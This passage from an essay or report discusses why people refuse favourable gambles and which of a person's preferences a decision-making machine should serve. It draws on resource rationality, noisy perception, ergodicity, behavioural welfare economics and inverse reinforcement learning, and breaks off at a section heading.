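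This explains why people's answers vary, but not why they lean toward refusing. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people give their limited attention to the most important possibilities, which are often the best and worst cases. This could make them too afraid of flying and too keen to buy lottery tickets. A player who pictures the $100 loss more often than it would occur will also refuse too many bets.

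It is unclear how good people's shortcuts are. In one line of research on planning, people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between good decisions and time, but agreed with the best strategy only about 55% of the time. In some perceptual tasks, people gather more information than is worth their time. Rahnev (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis vs. resource-rational humans*, objects that Lieder and Griffiths propose a research method but sometimes write as if people really were resource-rational. The difference matters because researchers using the method revise their assumed limits when a prediction fails, and with enough revisions almost any bias could look like a good use of limited resources.

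In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), Thomas Griffiths traces the character of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication. A machine can work out the running gamble despite such limits, since it takes only two multiplications and a subtraction. But machines also face limits on harder problems. Resource rationality builds on artificial intelligence research, in which a program is "bounded-optimal" if no other program would do better on the same hardware. A self-driving car that has to brake within a fraction of a second needs shortcuts too, but the best ones depend on its hardware, so they need not resemble a human driver's.

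Language models that answer without reasoning step by step may have limits more like those of people. That would fit the finding that reasoning models come closer to maximizing average payoff, although the two kinds of model also differ in their training.

### Noisy perception of amounts

People can read "$150" correctly and still have only a rough sense of how much it is. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, argue that this imprecision is enough to make someone look risk-averse even if they only want to maximize their average wealth.

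In their model, the brain places each amount on a logarithmic scale, where 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. The placement has a random error of typical size ν (nu). The brain also has a sense of how much amounts usually vary from one offer to the next, which the model calls σ (sigma). Because the signal is noisy, the best guess lies somewhere between the signal and a typical amount. The weight on the signal is

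β = σ² / (σ² + ν²)

With perfect perception, ν is 0 and β is 1. With noise, β is below 1, and the person underestimates large amounts by a greater proportion than small ones. In a choice between a sure amount C and a chance p of a prize X, the prize is normally the larger amount, so noise makes the gamble look worse than it is. The person accepts exactly half the time when

X / C = (1/p)^(1/β)

In a 1951 experiment, one participant was repeatedly offered an even chance of a prize for 5 cents. A 10-cent prize would have made the bet fair, but the participant accepted half the time only when the prize was about 10.7 cents, which corresponds to a β of about 0.91 in the formula. In the model, the required prize stays about 7% above the fair one however small the bet is, so it explains caution about small bets without implying absurd caution about large ones.

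Khaw and colleagues tested the model on 20 Columbia University students, who each made several hundred choices between a sure amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of a prize up to four times as large. The choices depended mainly on the ratio of the prize to the sure amount, as the model predicts. Students whose choices varied more from one trial to the next tended to be more cautious. Garcia and colleagues found the same connection when they repeated the study. They also found that people who were worse at judging which of two groups contained more items tended to be more variable and more cautious. There would be no obvious reason for caution to go with poor number perception if caution were simply a taste.

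Frydman and Jin (2020), in *Efficient Coding and Risky Choice*, provide further evidence by changing how often people saw particular amounts. They theorize that the brain perceives the most common amounts most accurately. Participants' willingness to take risks responded more to changes in the payoffs they saw often. Participants were also faster and more accurate at judging which of two numbers was larger when the numbers were familiar.

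None of this fully explains why someone would refuse the gamble in the running example. If a player expects gains and losses to cover the same range, noise shrinks the player's estimates of both in the same way. $150 still usually seems more than $100, so the basic model predicts that the player will usually accept. Khaw and colleagues show that loss aversion can follow if people expect gains and losses to have different ranges, but they leave open whether that is realistic.

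If a player is cautious because they perceive the amounts noisily, the machine should not copy that caution. The player wants more money on average and would choose the gamble if they perceived the amounts exactly, so their refusal can be improved on even though it isn't a mistake. An ordinary program stores 150 as exactly 150, so this reason for caution doesn't apply to it.

Language models are a less obvious case. *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) reports that these models keep numbers in order internally but place larger numbers closer together, much as people seem to do. Unlike random error, which permanently destroys information, this compression alone can be reversed. If a system always represents 150 by the same compressed value, it can convert that value back to 150. The finding therefore doesn't show that language models need to be cautious, especially since they can write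 out the calculation or use a calculator.

### Rules that fit the environment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues offer another defense of rules of thumb, which they call ecological rationality. They argue that a simple rule can beat a complicated calculation if the rule suits the environment in which people use it. Lieder and Griffiths also accept that more information and more reasoning don't always lead to better decisions.

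A simple rule can be more accurate than a calculation based on little data, because the calculation also reflects chance patterns in that data. Suppose nearly all coins land on tails between 45% and 55% of the time, and a machine has data from ten tosses of a new coin. If it uses only those tosses to estimate the chance of tails, its estimate will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. The rule "treat every coin as fair" is off by at most 5 points for nearly all coins. A fair coin also has about a 17% chance of landing on tails three times or fewer in ten tosses. A machine that relied only on that sample would reject the gamble in the report's running example, which is worth taking whenever the chance of tails is above 40%.

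A shortage of data affects a machine as much as a person. A machine with data from only ten tosses of a coin should give most weight to what is known about coins in general, but with 10,000 tosses it can drop the rule and rely on its own estimate.

Refusing bets from strangers may be another rule that fits its environment, because someone who offers a generous bet may know something about the coin. Suppose a quarter of the people who offer the running gamble have rigged the coin so that the player always loses. On average, accepting then pays

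¾ × 25 − ¼ × 100 = −$6.25

The player should refuse the bet, and so should a machine. A machine may need to be more cautious than a person, because if people learn that it accepts every bet with good stated odds, it will attract dishonest offers. In a laboratory where the experimenter really tosses a fair coin, refusing the bet out of the same caution is an error.

### The risk of ruin

A person who loses everything can't take the next good bet. Caution therefore makes sense when losses would use up a large part of someone's wealth, especially when gains and losses compound.

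Suppose a player repeatedly stakes all their wealth on a fair coin. Tails multiplies it by 1.5 and heads multiplies it by 0.6. The average multiplier is

½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05

so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But one tails and one heads multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a loss of 10% over two rounds, or about 5% a round, since √0.9 ≈ 0.949. After 100 rounds, players who started with $1,000 have about $131,500 on average, but the median player has $5.15. A few players with very long runs of luck account for the high average, and only about 14% finish with more than they started with.

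The physicist Ole Peters discusses this gamble in *The ergodicity problem in economics* (2019). A process is ergodic if the average over many people at one time equals the average for one person over a long time. In this gamble, the two averages have opposite signs. Peters concludes that a person should consider how fast their own wealth would grow over time, and that refusing a bet with a positive average payoff need not be a psychological quirk. He also argues that economists have gone wrong by assuming ergodicity.

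In *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem* (2020), Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang reply that expected utility theory makes no such assumption, because it doesn't need the choice to be repeated.

The reply is right about the theory. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, the player should also refuse under expected utility theory, because the average change in utility is ½ ln 1.5 + ½ ln 0.6, or about −0.05. But Peters's argument gives a reason to use logarithmic utility when someone faces many rounds and their results compound. It is less persuasive for a single round, or for someone who would accept probable poverty for a small chance of a fortune.

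The growth argument also supports much less caution than loss aversion does. With logarithmic utility, a player with wealth W should accept the running gamble if

(W + 150)(W − 100) > W²

which is true whenever W is above $300. A player with $200 should refuse and a player with $1,000 should accept, whereas a player who weighs losses 1.955 times as heavily as gains refuses in both cases. Even the multiplying gamble becomes attractive if the player can stake only part of their wealth. Staking a quarter each round gives the fastest long-run growth, about 0.6% a round.

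This reason for caution applies to a machine because the money at risk belongs to the player. The machine may calculate perfectly and face no danger itself, but a player with $200 is just as close to ruin when the machine chooses. If the player wants steady growth, a machine that maximizes the player's average dollars is maximizing the wrong quantity.

### A machine's own reasons for caution

A machine that estimates how good its options are tends to overrate the one it picks. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and choosing the highest favors those that are too high. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

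Suppose a machine compares ten unfamiliar bets. Bets of this kind are worth nothing on average, and their true values have a standard deviation of $25. The errors in the machine's estimates have a standard deviation of $50. If both follow a normal distribution, the highest of the ten estimates will be about $86 on average, but the bet it belongs to will be worth only about $17. The machine can correct for this by multiplying each estimate by

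25² / (25² + 50²) = 0.2

This has the same form as β in the model of noisy perception, but the uncertainty is now in the machine's estimates. If the alternative is a certain $25, an uncorrected machine takes the bet and a corrected one takes the $25. The corrected machine looks risk-averse but is still maximizing its average payoff. If the machine knows that the coin in the running gamble is fair, it doesn't need the correction, because its estimate has no error.

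Uncertainty about what the player wants can also justify caution. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the player needs the $100 for rent, in which case losing it would cause another $200 of harm. For a player who needs the money, the gamble is worth ½ × 150 − ½ × 300 = −$75. For one who doesn't, it is worth $25. The average is

0.7 × 25 − 0.3 × 75 = −$5

so the machine should refuse if it can't find out more. Asking is better still. If the machine asks first and accepts only when the player doesn't need the money, the average is 0.7 × 25 = $17.50, less whatever trouble the question causes. Uncertainty doesn't always favor refusal, however. If there were a good chance that the player needed exactly $150 more for an urgent repair, it could favor accepting.

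A third reason is that some actions can't be undone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the coin is rigged to make the player lose, and the machine will be able to test it tomorrow. Accepting today is worth 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 100 = $12.50 on average. Waiting for the test and accepting only if the coin is fair is worth 0.9 × 25 = $22.50. The machine should therefore refuse for now, even though the bet is favorable. If it could cancel the bet after a bad test, it would have no reason to wait.

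The stakes are higher when a machine could delete the only copy of a patient's records or give a drug with permanent side effects. But missing an opportunity can be irreversible too. If the offer expires today, the machine can't recover it later and should accept it.

### Why this caution is not loss aversion

The machine in these examples can give equal weight to gains and losses and still refuse, because of what it believes or what the player needs. New information or different circumstances can therefore change its choice without any change in how much it minds losing:

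| Reason for refusing the running gamble | When the machine would accept |
|---|---|
| It weighs losses more heavily than gains | The loss weight (λ) is below 1.5 |
| It protects the long-run growth of the player's wealth | The player has more than $300 |
| It suspects that the coin is rigged | The chance of rigging is below 20% |
| It doesn't know whether the player needs the $100 | The chance that they do is below 25% |
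| It can test the coin tomorrow | The test shows that the coin is fair |

An experimenter could easily confuse these reasons. If a machine believes that a quarter of such offers are rigged, it will risk losing $100 only for a prize above about $167. An experimenter who assumes the machine trusts the coin would calculate a λ of 1.67 and call the machine loss-averse. Letting the machine test the coin would settle the question, because λ would then drop to 1.

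Describing the same bet differently also helps to distinguish loss aversion from suspicion of a rigged coin. If the host first collects $100 and then offers a choice between getting it back and an even chance of $250, a loss-averse player who has got used to having $900 will gamble. A machine that assigns a 25% chance to the coin being rigged against it will still refuse, because the gamble then pays $93.75 on average, which is less than the $100 it could take back.

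A designer could still give the machine a λ of 1.67 instead of modeling dishonest offers. The machine would then refuse the running gamble from a stranger, as it should. But it would also refuse after its own tests had shown the coin to be fair, giving up an average of $25 each time.

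## Which of a person's preferences should a machine serve?

Suppose the coin in the running gamble is fair, the machine has the correct odds, and the player has $1,000 and no urgent use for it. The player still wants to refuse because they weigh a loss 1.955 times as heavily as an equal gain. A machine deciding for this player could follow the choice they would make now, the choice they would make after reflection, or its own judgement of what is best for them.

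Given the choice now, the player would refuse the gamble. A machine that follows that choice needs no theory of what is good for the player and never overrules them. But it also repeats their clear errors. If the player mistakes the gamble's mirror (Oprea's riskless version, which always pays the average) for a lottery and refuses it, the machine turns down a guaranteed $25.

What a person would choose after reflection is harder to know. One player might work out that refusing costs $25 on average and decide that the fear of losing wasn't a good enough reason to refuse, while another might do the same sum and still refuse. The machine has to predict which of these a given player would do.

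What is best for the player can differ from both. A recovering gambler might want to accept even after careful thought, although a win would draw them back to the casino. Someone who plans to give any winnings to a hospital may also want to accept, but the hospital would get the $150 and the player would bear any loss. The philosopher Daniel Hausman uses cases like these to argue that satisfying a person's preferences isn't the same as making them better off, though their preferences are often good evidence of what would. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) argues instead that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. If that is right, a fully informed choice after reflection is also the best one for the player.

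### Removing suspect choices

Economists have traditionally judged what is good for people by what they choose, which works only if people's choices are consistent. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a well-known case where they aren't. In 1990, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler let some students choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, and these students valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students were given the mug first and could then sell it, and their median price was $7.12. Both groups could leave with either a mug or money, so the difference looks like loss aversion. Owning a mug for a few minutes is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

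Behavioural welfare economics tries to measure how well off people are when their choices conflict in this way. *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* (Thoma, 2020) explains and defends a cautious method proposed by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. The analyst first discards choices that are clearly mistakes. Among the rest, option A counts as better for a person than option B if the person never chooses B when both are available. If the remaining choices conflict, the analyst leaves the two options unranked.

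Suppose the player refuses the bet for any prize below $195.50 when the host describes it as a possible $100 loss and a possible gain. When the host describes it as keeping $1,000 or taking an even chance of $900 and some larger total, the same player considers only the average and accepts the bet for any prize above $100. The player would then accept a $250 prize under both descriptions, so the machine should accept it too. The machine should refuse an $80 prize, because the player would refuse it under both. For prizes between $100 and $195.50, the player's choice depends on the description. The $150 prize in the running example is in this range, so the method gives the machine no reason to prefer either option.

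The machine gets an answer only if it can discard one of the two choices. In Bernheim's later version of the method, a choice is a mistake if the person understood the options in a way that conflicted with information they had, and would have chosen differently had they understood them correctly. Suppose the player wrongly thought heads would cost $150. With a λ of 1.955, they would refuse the real bet too, so their refusal still counts. With a λ of 1.2, they would have taken the real bet, so the machine can discard the refusal, and only the acceptance remains. Loss aversion alone is not a mistake of this kind, because a loss-averse player can understand the bet perfectly.

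### Purified preferences

In preference purification, the analyst treats inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructs the preferences the person would have acted on had they reasoned correctly. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler popularized a version of this in their book *Nudge*. They want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", and they count a decision as bad if the person would not have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

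Han Bleichrodt, Jose-Luis Pinto-Prades and Peter Wakker turned the idea into a calculation in 2001. In their typical case, a physician must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered survey questions about risky treatments, but the answers violate expected utility theory. The physician fits prospect theory to the answers, keeps the patient's values for the outcomes, and removes loss aversion and the distortion of probabilities. The physician then picks the treatment with the highest expected utility.

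The same calculation settles the running gamble at once. With Tversky and Kahneman's values (exponents of 0.88 and a λ of 2.25) and undistorted odds, the gamble scores

½ × 82.2 − 2.25 × ½ × 57.5 = −23.6

With λ set to 1, the bet scores +12.3, so the machine accepts. It would have accepted for anyone whose exponents for gains and losses are equal, however much they disliked losing. The corrected player can never refuse a 50-50 bet with a larger possible gain than loss, so making the correction means assuming from the start that such refusals are mistakes.

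Purification also does not remove every inconsistency. Thoma (2023) points out in *Merely Means Paternalist?* that the corrected preferences can still depend on the reference point in other ways. Suppose the host first collects $100 and then offers a choice between returning it and tossing a coin for $100 plus the prize. Under the corrected values, a player who has got used to having $900 takes this gamble only if the prize is above about $120, whereas any prize above $100 is enough in the original version. Even after purification, a player offered a $110 prize would therefore accept in the original version and refuse in this one.

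### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues argue that purification treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but the shell distorts them when the person chooses. Psychologists have found no such agent. They can use the way a cafeteria display directs attention to explain why people pick the cake when it is in front and the fruit when the fruit is in front, and this explanation doesn't require either choice to be the true one.

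They also question whether these choices involve a reasoning error. Someone who makes the Allais choices behaves as if they had the odds wrong, but they have just read the odds and could repeat them correctly. Similarly, a loss-averse player behaves as if heads would cost them $195.50, but they know it costs $100, so removing their loss aversion doesn't correct a false belief.

Some choices still count as mistakes despite this criticism. Infante and colleagues accept that a household errs if it pays more than necessary for exactly the same electricity, because prices rank the tariffs objectively. Refusing the mirror's certain $25 is the same kind of error. The running gamble has no comparable ranking, unless one assumes that the player should care only about average dollars.

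A physician with an unconscious patient still has to choose a treatment. Infante and colleagues therefore suggest "regularisation", which means adjusting a person's inconsistent answers to fit the model the decision-maker wants to use, without claiming to have found what the person really wanted. The arithmetic can be the same as in a method that does make that claim, but Sugden says regularisation makes the decision-maker's value judgements explicit instead of disguising them as facts about true preferences. A company that sets λ to 1 in its product would have to tell users that it has decided to ignore loss aversion, and could not claim that they don't really mind losing.

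### Purification without an inner agent

Hausman replied that purifying preferences does not require an inner agent. Joe, for example, cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges. We can conclude from this that he would rather have fruit than cake, without supposing that a hidden part of him has already weighed everything up.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answer in *'On the Econ within'* by adding details to the story. Joe also values small pleasures and thinks life should leave room for spontaneity. In front of the mirror, he notices his waistline and regrets eating the cake. In the cafeteria, hungry, he would regret not having brought enough money to buy it. His regrets support both eating the cake and skipping it, so Hausman needs a reason to trust Joe's judgment at the mirror over his judgment in the cafeteria. Asking Joe which judgment reflects his true self may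 not help, since his answer could also depend on where he is when asked.

A loss-averse player can go through the same thing. Offered a favourable bet, they picture losing $100 and refuse. At the end of the year, they add up the favourable bets they turned down and wish they had accepted them. But if they had accepted one and lost, they would have wished they had refused. A machine that acts on the player's regret has to decide whether to use the regret they would feel just after a loss or the regret they feel after a year of refusals.

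Hausman also suggested eliciting preferences in settings free of bias. But people sometimes put a higher price on the option they rejected than on the one they chose. Neither asking for a choice nor asking for a price is obviously biased, so the experimenter can't tell which answer to believe.

Another way to define purified preferences without an inner agent is to make no claims about how people reason. Philosophers call a person structurally rational when their beliefs, intentions and preferences fit together, however they came to have them. A person's purified preferences are then the preferences of an imaginary version of them who is structurally rational and whose attitudes otherwise differ as little as possible from their own. If Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and believes the choice is his, then the imaginary Joe intends to choose fruit.

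This definition avoids the psychological objection, but it often gives more than one answer. Joe would be just as consistent if he gave up his intention to stay healthy. The player who refuses the gamble under one description and accepts it under the other can become consistent by always accepting or always refusing, and either way one preference changes. Defenders of the definition can break such ties with outside evidence about what usually makes lives go well. That works fairly well for Joe, since health matters to almost everything else he does. It works badly for the gamble, because people usually benefit both from having extra money and from not having to worry about losing it.

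Another question is why the real player should care what the imaginary one wants. The best answer is that the imaginary player's purified preferences are evidence of what is good for the real player, since muddled preferences are a poor guide to anyone's welfare. The machine then serves the real player's welfare and uses the purified preferences only as evidence of it.

### If true preferences depend on context

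All these versions of purification assume that what a person truly prefers stays the same when irrelevant details change. But someone has to decide which details are irrelevant. Infante and colleagues cite the economist Michael Bacharach, who held that decision theory alone can't determine when two options are "the same thing". For a player who starts with $1,000, an economist treats losing $100 and ending up with $900 as the same outcome, but the player may see the loss as a defeat.

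If true preferences can vary with context, the machine needs information about why a choice changed before it corrects anything. A player who refuses a bet late at night because they are too tired to read the odds has made an error, but one who refuses in front of their children to avoid teaching them to gamble has responded to something that matters. The machine would record the same pattern in both cases, refusal in some settings and acceptance in others.

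*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* identifies four axioms that economists have used to infer welfare from choices. To make the conflict more exact, the table applies them to a player who refuses the gamble when the host describes gains and losses but accepts it when the host describes total wealth. The definitions follow *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (Lecouteux and Mitrouchev, 2026).

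| Axiom | What it requires | Result for this player |
|---|---|---|
| Normative individualism | An option is better for a person only if they would choose it in some context, and it is better if they would choose it in every context | Either option could be better |
| Behavioural context-independence | The person chooses the same way in every context | The player violates it |
| Normative context-independence | What is better for the person is the same in every context | One option is better under both descriptions |
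| Consumer sovereignty | In each context, the better option is the one the person chooses there | Refusing is better under one description, accepting under the other |

If people chose the same way in every context, normative individualism would imply both normative context-independence and consumer sovereignty, and economists could infer welfare from choices. This player's choices vary with context, so the two axioms contradict each other. Purification needs normative context-independence, which is hard to justify for someone whose choices depend on context. The working paper calls this an impossibility result, though it concludes only that there may be no general way to infer true preferences from inconsistent choices. People may still have true preferences, but whoever builds the machine has to pick one of the two axioms, and collecting more data on the player's choices won't show which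 one to pick.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also warn against fixing in advance what is good for people. If a designer decides that accepting favourable bets is best for everyone, the machine will accept the gamble in the running example even for a player who would refuse it however it was described. This violates even normative individualism, the weakest demand on welfare in the table. They propose consumer autonomy, a weaker form of consumer sovereignty that leaves room for correcting errors.

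### Protecting opportunity instead

Robert Sugden would give up ranking the options. Under his opportunity criterion, as Thoma summarises it, a person is better off whenever they gain options and lose none. He thinks economists should advise individual citizens instead of an imagined planner who looks after them. Each citizen can see why it is useful to have more options, whatever they later want. People who know that their choices depend on context may still want others to respect those choices.

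By this criterion, a machine that lets the player accept or refuse is better than one that always accepts or one that always refuses. The criterion does not rank the last two, since neither offers the other's option. It therefore supports giving players a setting for loss aversion, but it gives designers no basis for choosing the default. This limit applies even when the answer seems easy. If the player would accept a $250 prize under every description, the machine should accept according to Bernheim and Rangel's method, but the opportunity criterion still supports only leaving the choice open.

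Thoma agrees with much of Sugden's attack on purification and presents it as a dilemma. If purified preferences are supposed to be real states of mind, people who choose inconsistently are always acting against their own better judgement, but people who make the Allais choices don't seem to be. If purified preferences are only hypothetical, they may have little to do with what the person cares about. For example, someone who already knew everything in print would not want to read, but that is no reason to take books away from a person who lacks that knowledge.

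Thoma doesn't think this dilemma forces anyone to adopt the opportunity criterion, because Bernheim and Rangel's method avoids it if welfare depends on more basic desires, such as wanting money or security. People form preferences between particular options by weighing these desires on the spot. The desires are often too vague to determine which option to choose, so a person can weigh them differently on different days without making a mistake. In *Can welfare economics avoid paternalism after the behavioural turn?* (2022), she gives the example of her own choice of milk, which depends a lot on the coffee machine's default setting.

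Thoma's reading fits the running gamble well. A player who wants both to make more money and to avoid painful losses may have no exact exchange rate between the two. When the gamble sets a $150 gain against a $100 loss, the choice is close enough for the wording to decide it. When the gain is $250, the choice is no longer that close. The machine can then rank options for the player where the ranking is clear, which Sugden's criterion never allows, without inventing an exact λ.

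### When ignoring loss aversion is paternalism

Thoma defines paternalism as interfering in a person's affairs without their consent and for their own good. It need not restrict anyone. She counts a welfare state as paternalistic if it hands out food instead of money because it doubts people would spend the money well.

A machine fits the definition if it accepts the running gamble for a reluctant player because accepting is better for them. It doesn't fit if the player asked it to maximise average winnings, because they then consented. It also doesn't fit if the designers left out loss aversion only because that was easier to program. The player may still have a complaint, but it would be that the machine ignored their preferences, not that it overrode them for the player's own good. A machine that tells the player that the gamble pays $25 on average, and then does as they ask, leaves the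 decision to them.

Those who want to correct loss aversion usually defend this as means paternalism, a mild form of paternalism that respects a person's goals and corrects only how they pursue them. Thoma argues that removing loss aversion and probability distortion goes further than that. Bob values a second $50 as much as the first but still prefers a certain $50 to an even chance of $100. A machine that made this correction would preserve how much Bob values money but ignore his caution, so it would gamble for him as soon as the prize passed $100. Expected utility theory doesn't require this, since it also permits Bob's choice. The machine would impose a different attitude to risk on him, although how much risk to take in pursuing a goal is arguably up to the person whose goal it is.

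Her objection is weaker for $100 than for large amounts. Rabin showed that anyone who satisfies expected utility theory and has a reasonable attitude to large bets must be nearly risk-neutral about small ones. Suppose, as Thoma grants for the sake of argument, that the player accepts this theory as a standard for their own choices. A machine that accepts the gamble in the running example then imposes little of its own attitude to risk. A machine that swaps someone's secure job for a gamble on a better one could impose much more, because the theory permits a wide range of attitudes to large risks.

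Correcting how someone pursues their goals needs a justification, even when the correction is accurate. People who oppose paternalism often think we should respect a person's goals even when those goals are bad for them. Thoma asks why the same respect shouldn't extend to a poor choice of means. One answer is that people usually welcome help in getting what they already want, such as being told they have misread a price. But this is a stronger reason to offer the correction than to make it without telling them.

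### When reflection has several endpoints

The idea of serving considered preferences works best if reflection leads to a single answer. Infante and colleagues examine the statistician Leonard Savage's account of his own reflection on the Allais choices. Savage first preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble that would probably pay at least as much, and a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Together, these preferences violated his own axioms. He rewrote all four options as prizes on 100 lottery tickets and saw that the options in each choice differed only on tickets 1 to 11. He then asked himself whether he would trade a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He would not, so he switched his second preference to the 11% chance of $500,000 and felt that he had corrected an error.

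Yet the lottery tickets didn't show Savage which preference to change. His new question gave him a third preference, which he happened to trust more than the others. If he had felt surest about going for the $2.5 million when both chances were small, he could have kept that choice and given up the certain $500,000 instead. Either revision would have satisfied his axioms without any error in logic. A machine that had to choose for him before he reconsidered could not have worked out his considered preference from the axioms and his first answers.

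The running gamble has the same problem. A player thinks about 100 tosses, sees that refusing them all would almost certainly leave them poorer, and decides to accept. If the same player had first imagined explaining a lost $100 to their partner, they might have decided to refuse. They could be calm and fully informed in either case.

Avoiding becoming a money pump may be a reason for a rational person to settle on one answer and stick to it, but it doesn't determine which answer. Nor is consistency necessary to avoid being money-pumped. Infante and colleagues note that someone who never exchanges anything can't become a money pump, although no stable set of preferences explains their behaviour. Thoma adds that the real player hasn't settled the matter, even if a perfectly rational version of them would do so arbitrarily. A machine that acts on the arbitrary answer may overrule a choice that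 was never against the player's interests.

A better response is to put a player's considered preference ahead of their actual choice only if every reasonable way of thinking the choice through leads to the same answer. The mirror passes this test, since nobody who understands it would turn down $25. So does Rabin and Weizsäcker's pair of choices, in which one combination pays $10 more at the same odds. The running gamble probably fails it for many players, and then there is no considered preference that would justify overriding their refusal.

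Helping the player to reflect raises a further difficulty, because the machine has to choose how to describe the bet. It has to mention something first, just as Sunstein and Thaler's cafeteria director has to put some food at the front of the counter. The player may accept if the description begins with the average gain of $25 and refuse if it begins with the $100 loss. The machine can show both descriptions and check whether the answers agree. If they don't, following the player's choice in the moment gives whoever words the offer some power over the decision. The player may therefore prefer to fix a rule in advance, such as accepting any 50-50 bet that could win at least 1.5 times what it could lose. A machine that follows the rule has the player's consent, though a player who has changed their mind by the time the coin is tossed could reasonably ask why the earlier decision should bind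 them.

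## Can a machine learn what people want from biased choices?

Few players will write down a rule for every bet they might face, so a machine usually has to infer what a player wants from the player's past choices. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods for doing this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives each outcome a number, and the machine learns behaviour that earns a high total. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine is given the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it.

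They need some assumption about how well people choose. As *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) describes it, the usual assumption is that people choose the best option for their aims, apart from random noise. For the running gamble, a common version of this assumption is

P(accept) = e^(αA) / (e^(αA) + e^(αR))

Here A is the utility of accepting, R is the utility of refusing, and α (alpha) measures how reliably the player picks the better option. At α = 0 the player chooses at random, and at very high values the player almost always picks the better option. A player who cares only about average dollars has A = 25 and R = 0, so when α = 0.04, they accept 73% of the time.

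Under this assumption, a player who prefers to accept can never refuse more than half the time. If the player refuses nine times out of ten, the method infers that they prefer to refuse and, with α at 0.04, that they value refusing about $55 more than accepting. This is wrong if the player wanted the money and kept making the same mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) gives the example of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model that treats mistakes as random noise could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

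### The same refusals, different aims

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot determine what someone wants. They model a person as a reward function, which represents the person's aims, and a planner, which turns those aims into choices and includes the person's biases. An explanation of someone's behaviour is a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

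They grant the machine perfect knowledge of what the person would do in every situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. Three explanations always fit:

- The person is rational, and their only aim is to do exactly what they do. Each action they take earns 1 point and every other action earns 0.
- The person is anti-rational, meaning that they always pick the worst option for their aims, and their aims are the reverse of the ones above.
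- The person has no aims, and their planner produces the same behaviour whatever the reward function.

None of these is plausible, but the same construction can pair any reward function with a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour, so the machine can't rule out any aim. It can't play safe either, because whatever it does, there is some possible aim by which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

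Suppose two players are offered the running gamble. One weighs each dollar lost 1.955 times as heavily as a dollar won and calculates correctly. The other values all dollars equally but overestimates every loss by 95.5%, so they count a $100 loss as $195.50. Both score the gamble at −22.75 and refuse it. They will also make the same choice on every other bet, because both multiply losses by 1.955.

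| Explanation of the refusal | What the player wants | How the player chooses | Choice that would serve the player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of losses | To win money and, even more, to avoid losing it | Correctly | Refuse |
| Miscalculation | To have more money on average | Overestimates losses by 95.5% | Accept |
| Anti-rationality | To lose money and avoid winning it | Always picks the worst option for this aim | Accept |
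| No aim | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule | Neither is better |

Observing more kinds of bets doesn't help the machine tell what the player wants. Suppose the player refuses the gamble but accepts a riskless version that always pays $25. They may dislike real losses, or they may miscalculate only when chance is involved. The theorem also applies if the machine asks the player, because what people say is part of their behaviour. The machine still has to assume something about how their words relate to their aims.

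Examining how a person reaches a choice could in principle help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a strong hand and stays in against Bob, who has been betting with great confidence. Her choice fits two aims that are exact opposites in this hand. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have judged from his confidence that he will. If Alice were a computer program and we knew what each part of it stood for, we could read whether she estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, but nobody can yet read a human brain in this way.

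### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that this measure favours the absurd explanations.

If an explanation fits, running its planner on its aims reproduces all of the behaviour, so the explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does the same. Each of the three absurd explanations is that program with a few lines added, so all three are close to the minimum length. A realistic explanation probably has to be longer, because it must also record how far each choice reflects a bias. In one study, for example, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

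Comparing simplicity also doesn't distinguish a realistic explanation from its opposite. Negating both the planner and the aims leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length. In the running example of the gamble, the rule "refuse if 1.955 times the loss exceeds the gain" describes the behaviour completely, and attributing the 1.955 to the player's aims takes about as much code as attributing it to their arithmetic.

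Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer, and they support this with informal arguments. But program length depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest. Penalising slow programs as well as long ones doesn't change the result, however.

The theorem also doesn't show that inferring aims is hopeless. People do it all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. Hardly anyone would object to a machine that assumes people don't systematically seek the opposite of what they want. That assumption rules out the anti-rational explanation, but it doesn't settle whether a choice reflects a dislike of losses or a miscalculation.

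### Building in known biases

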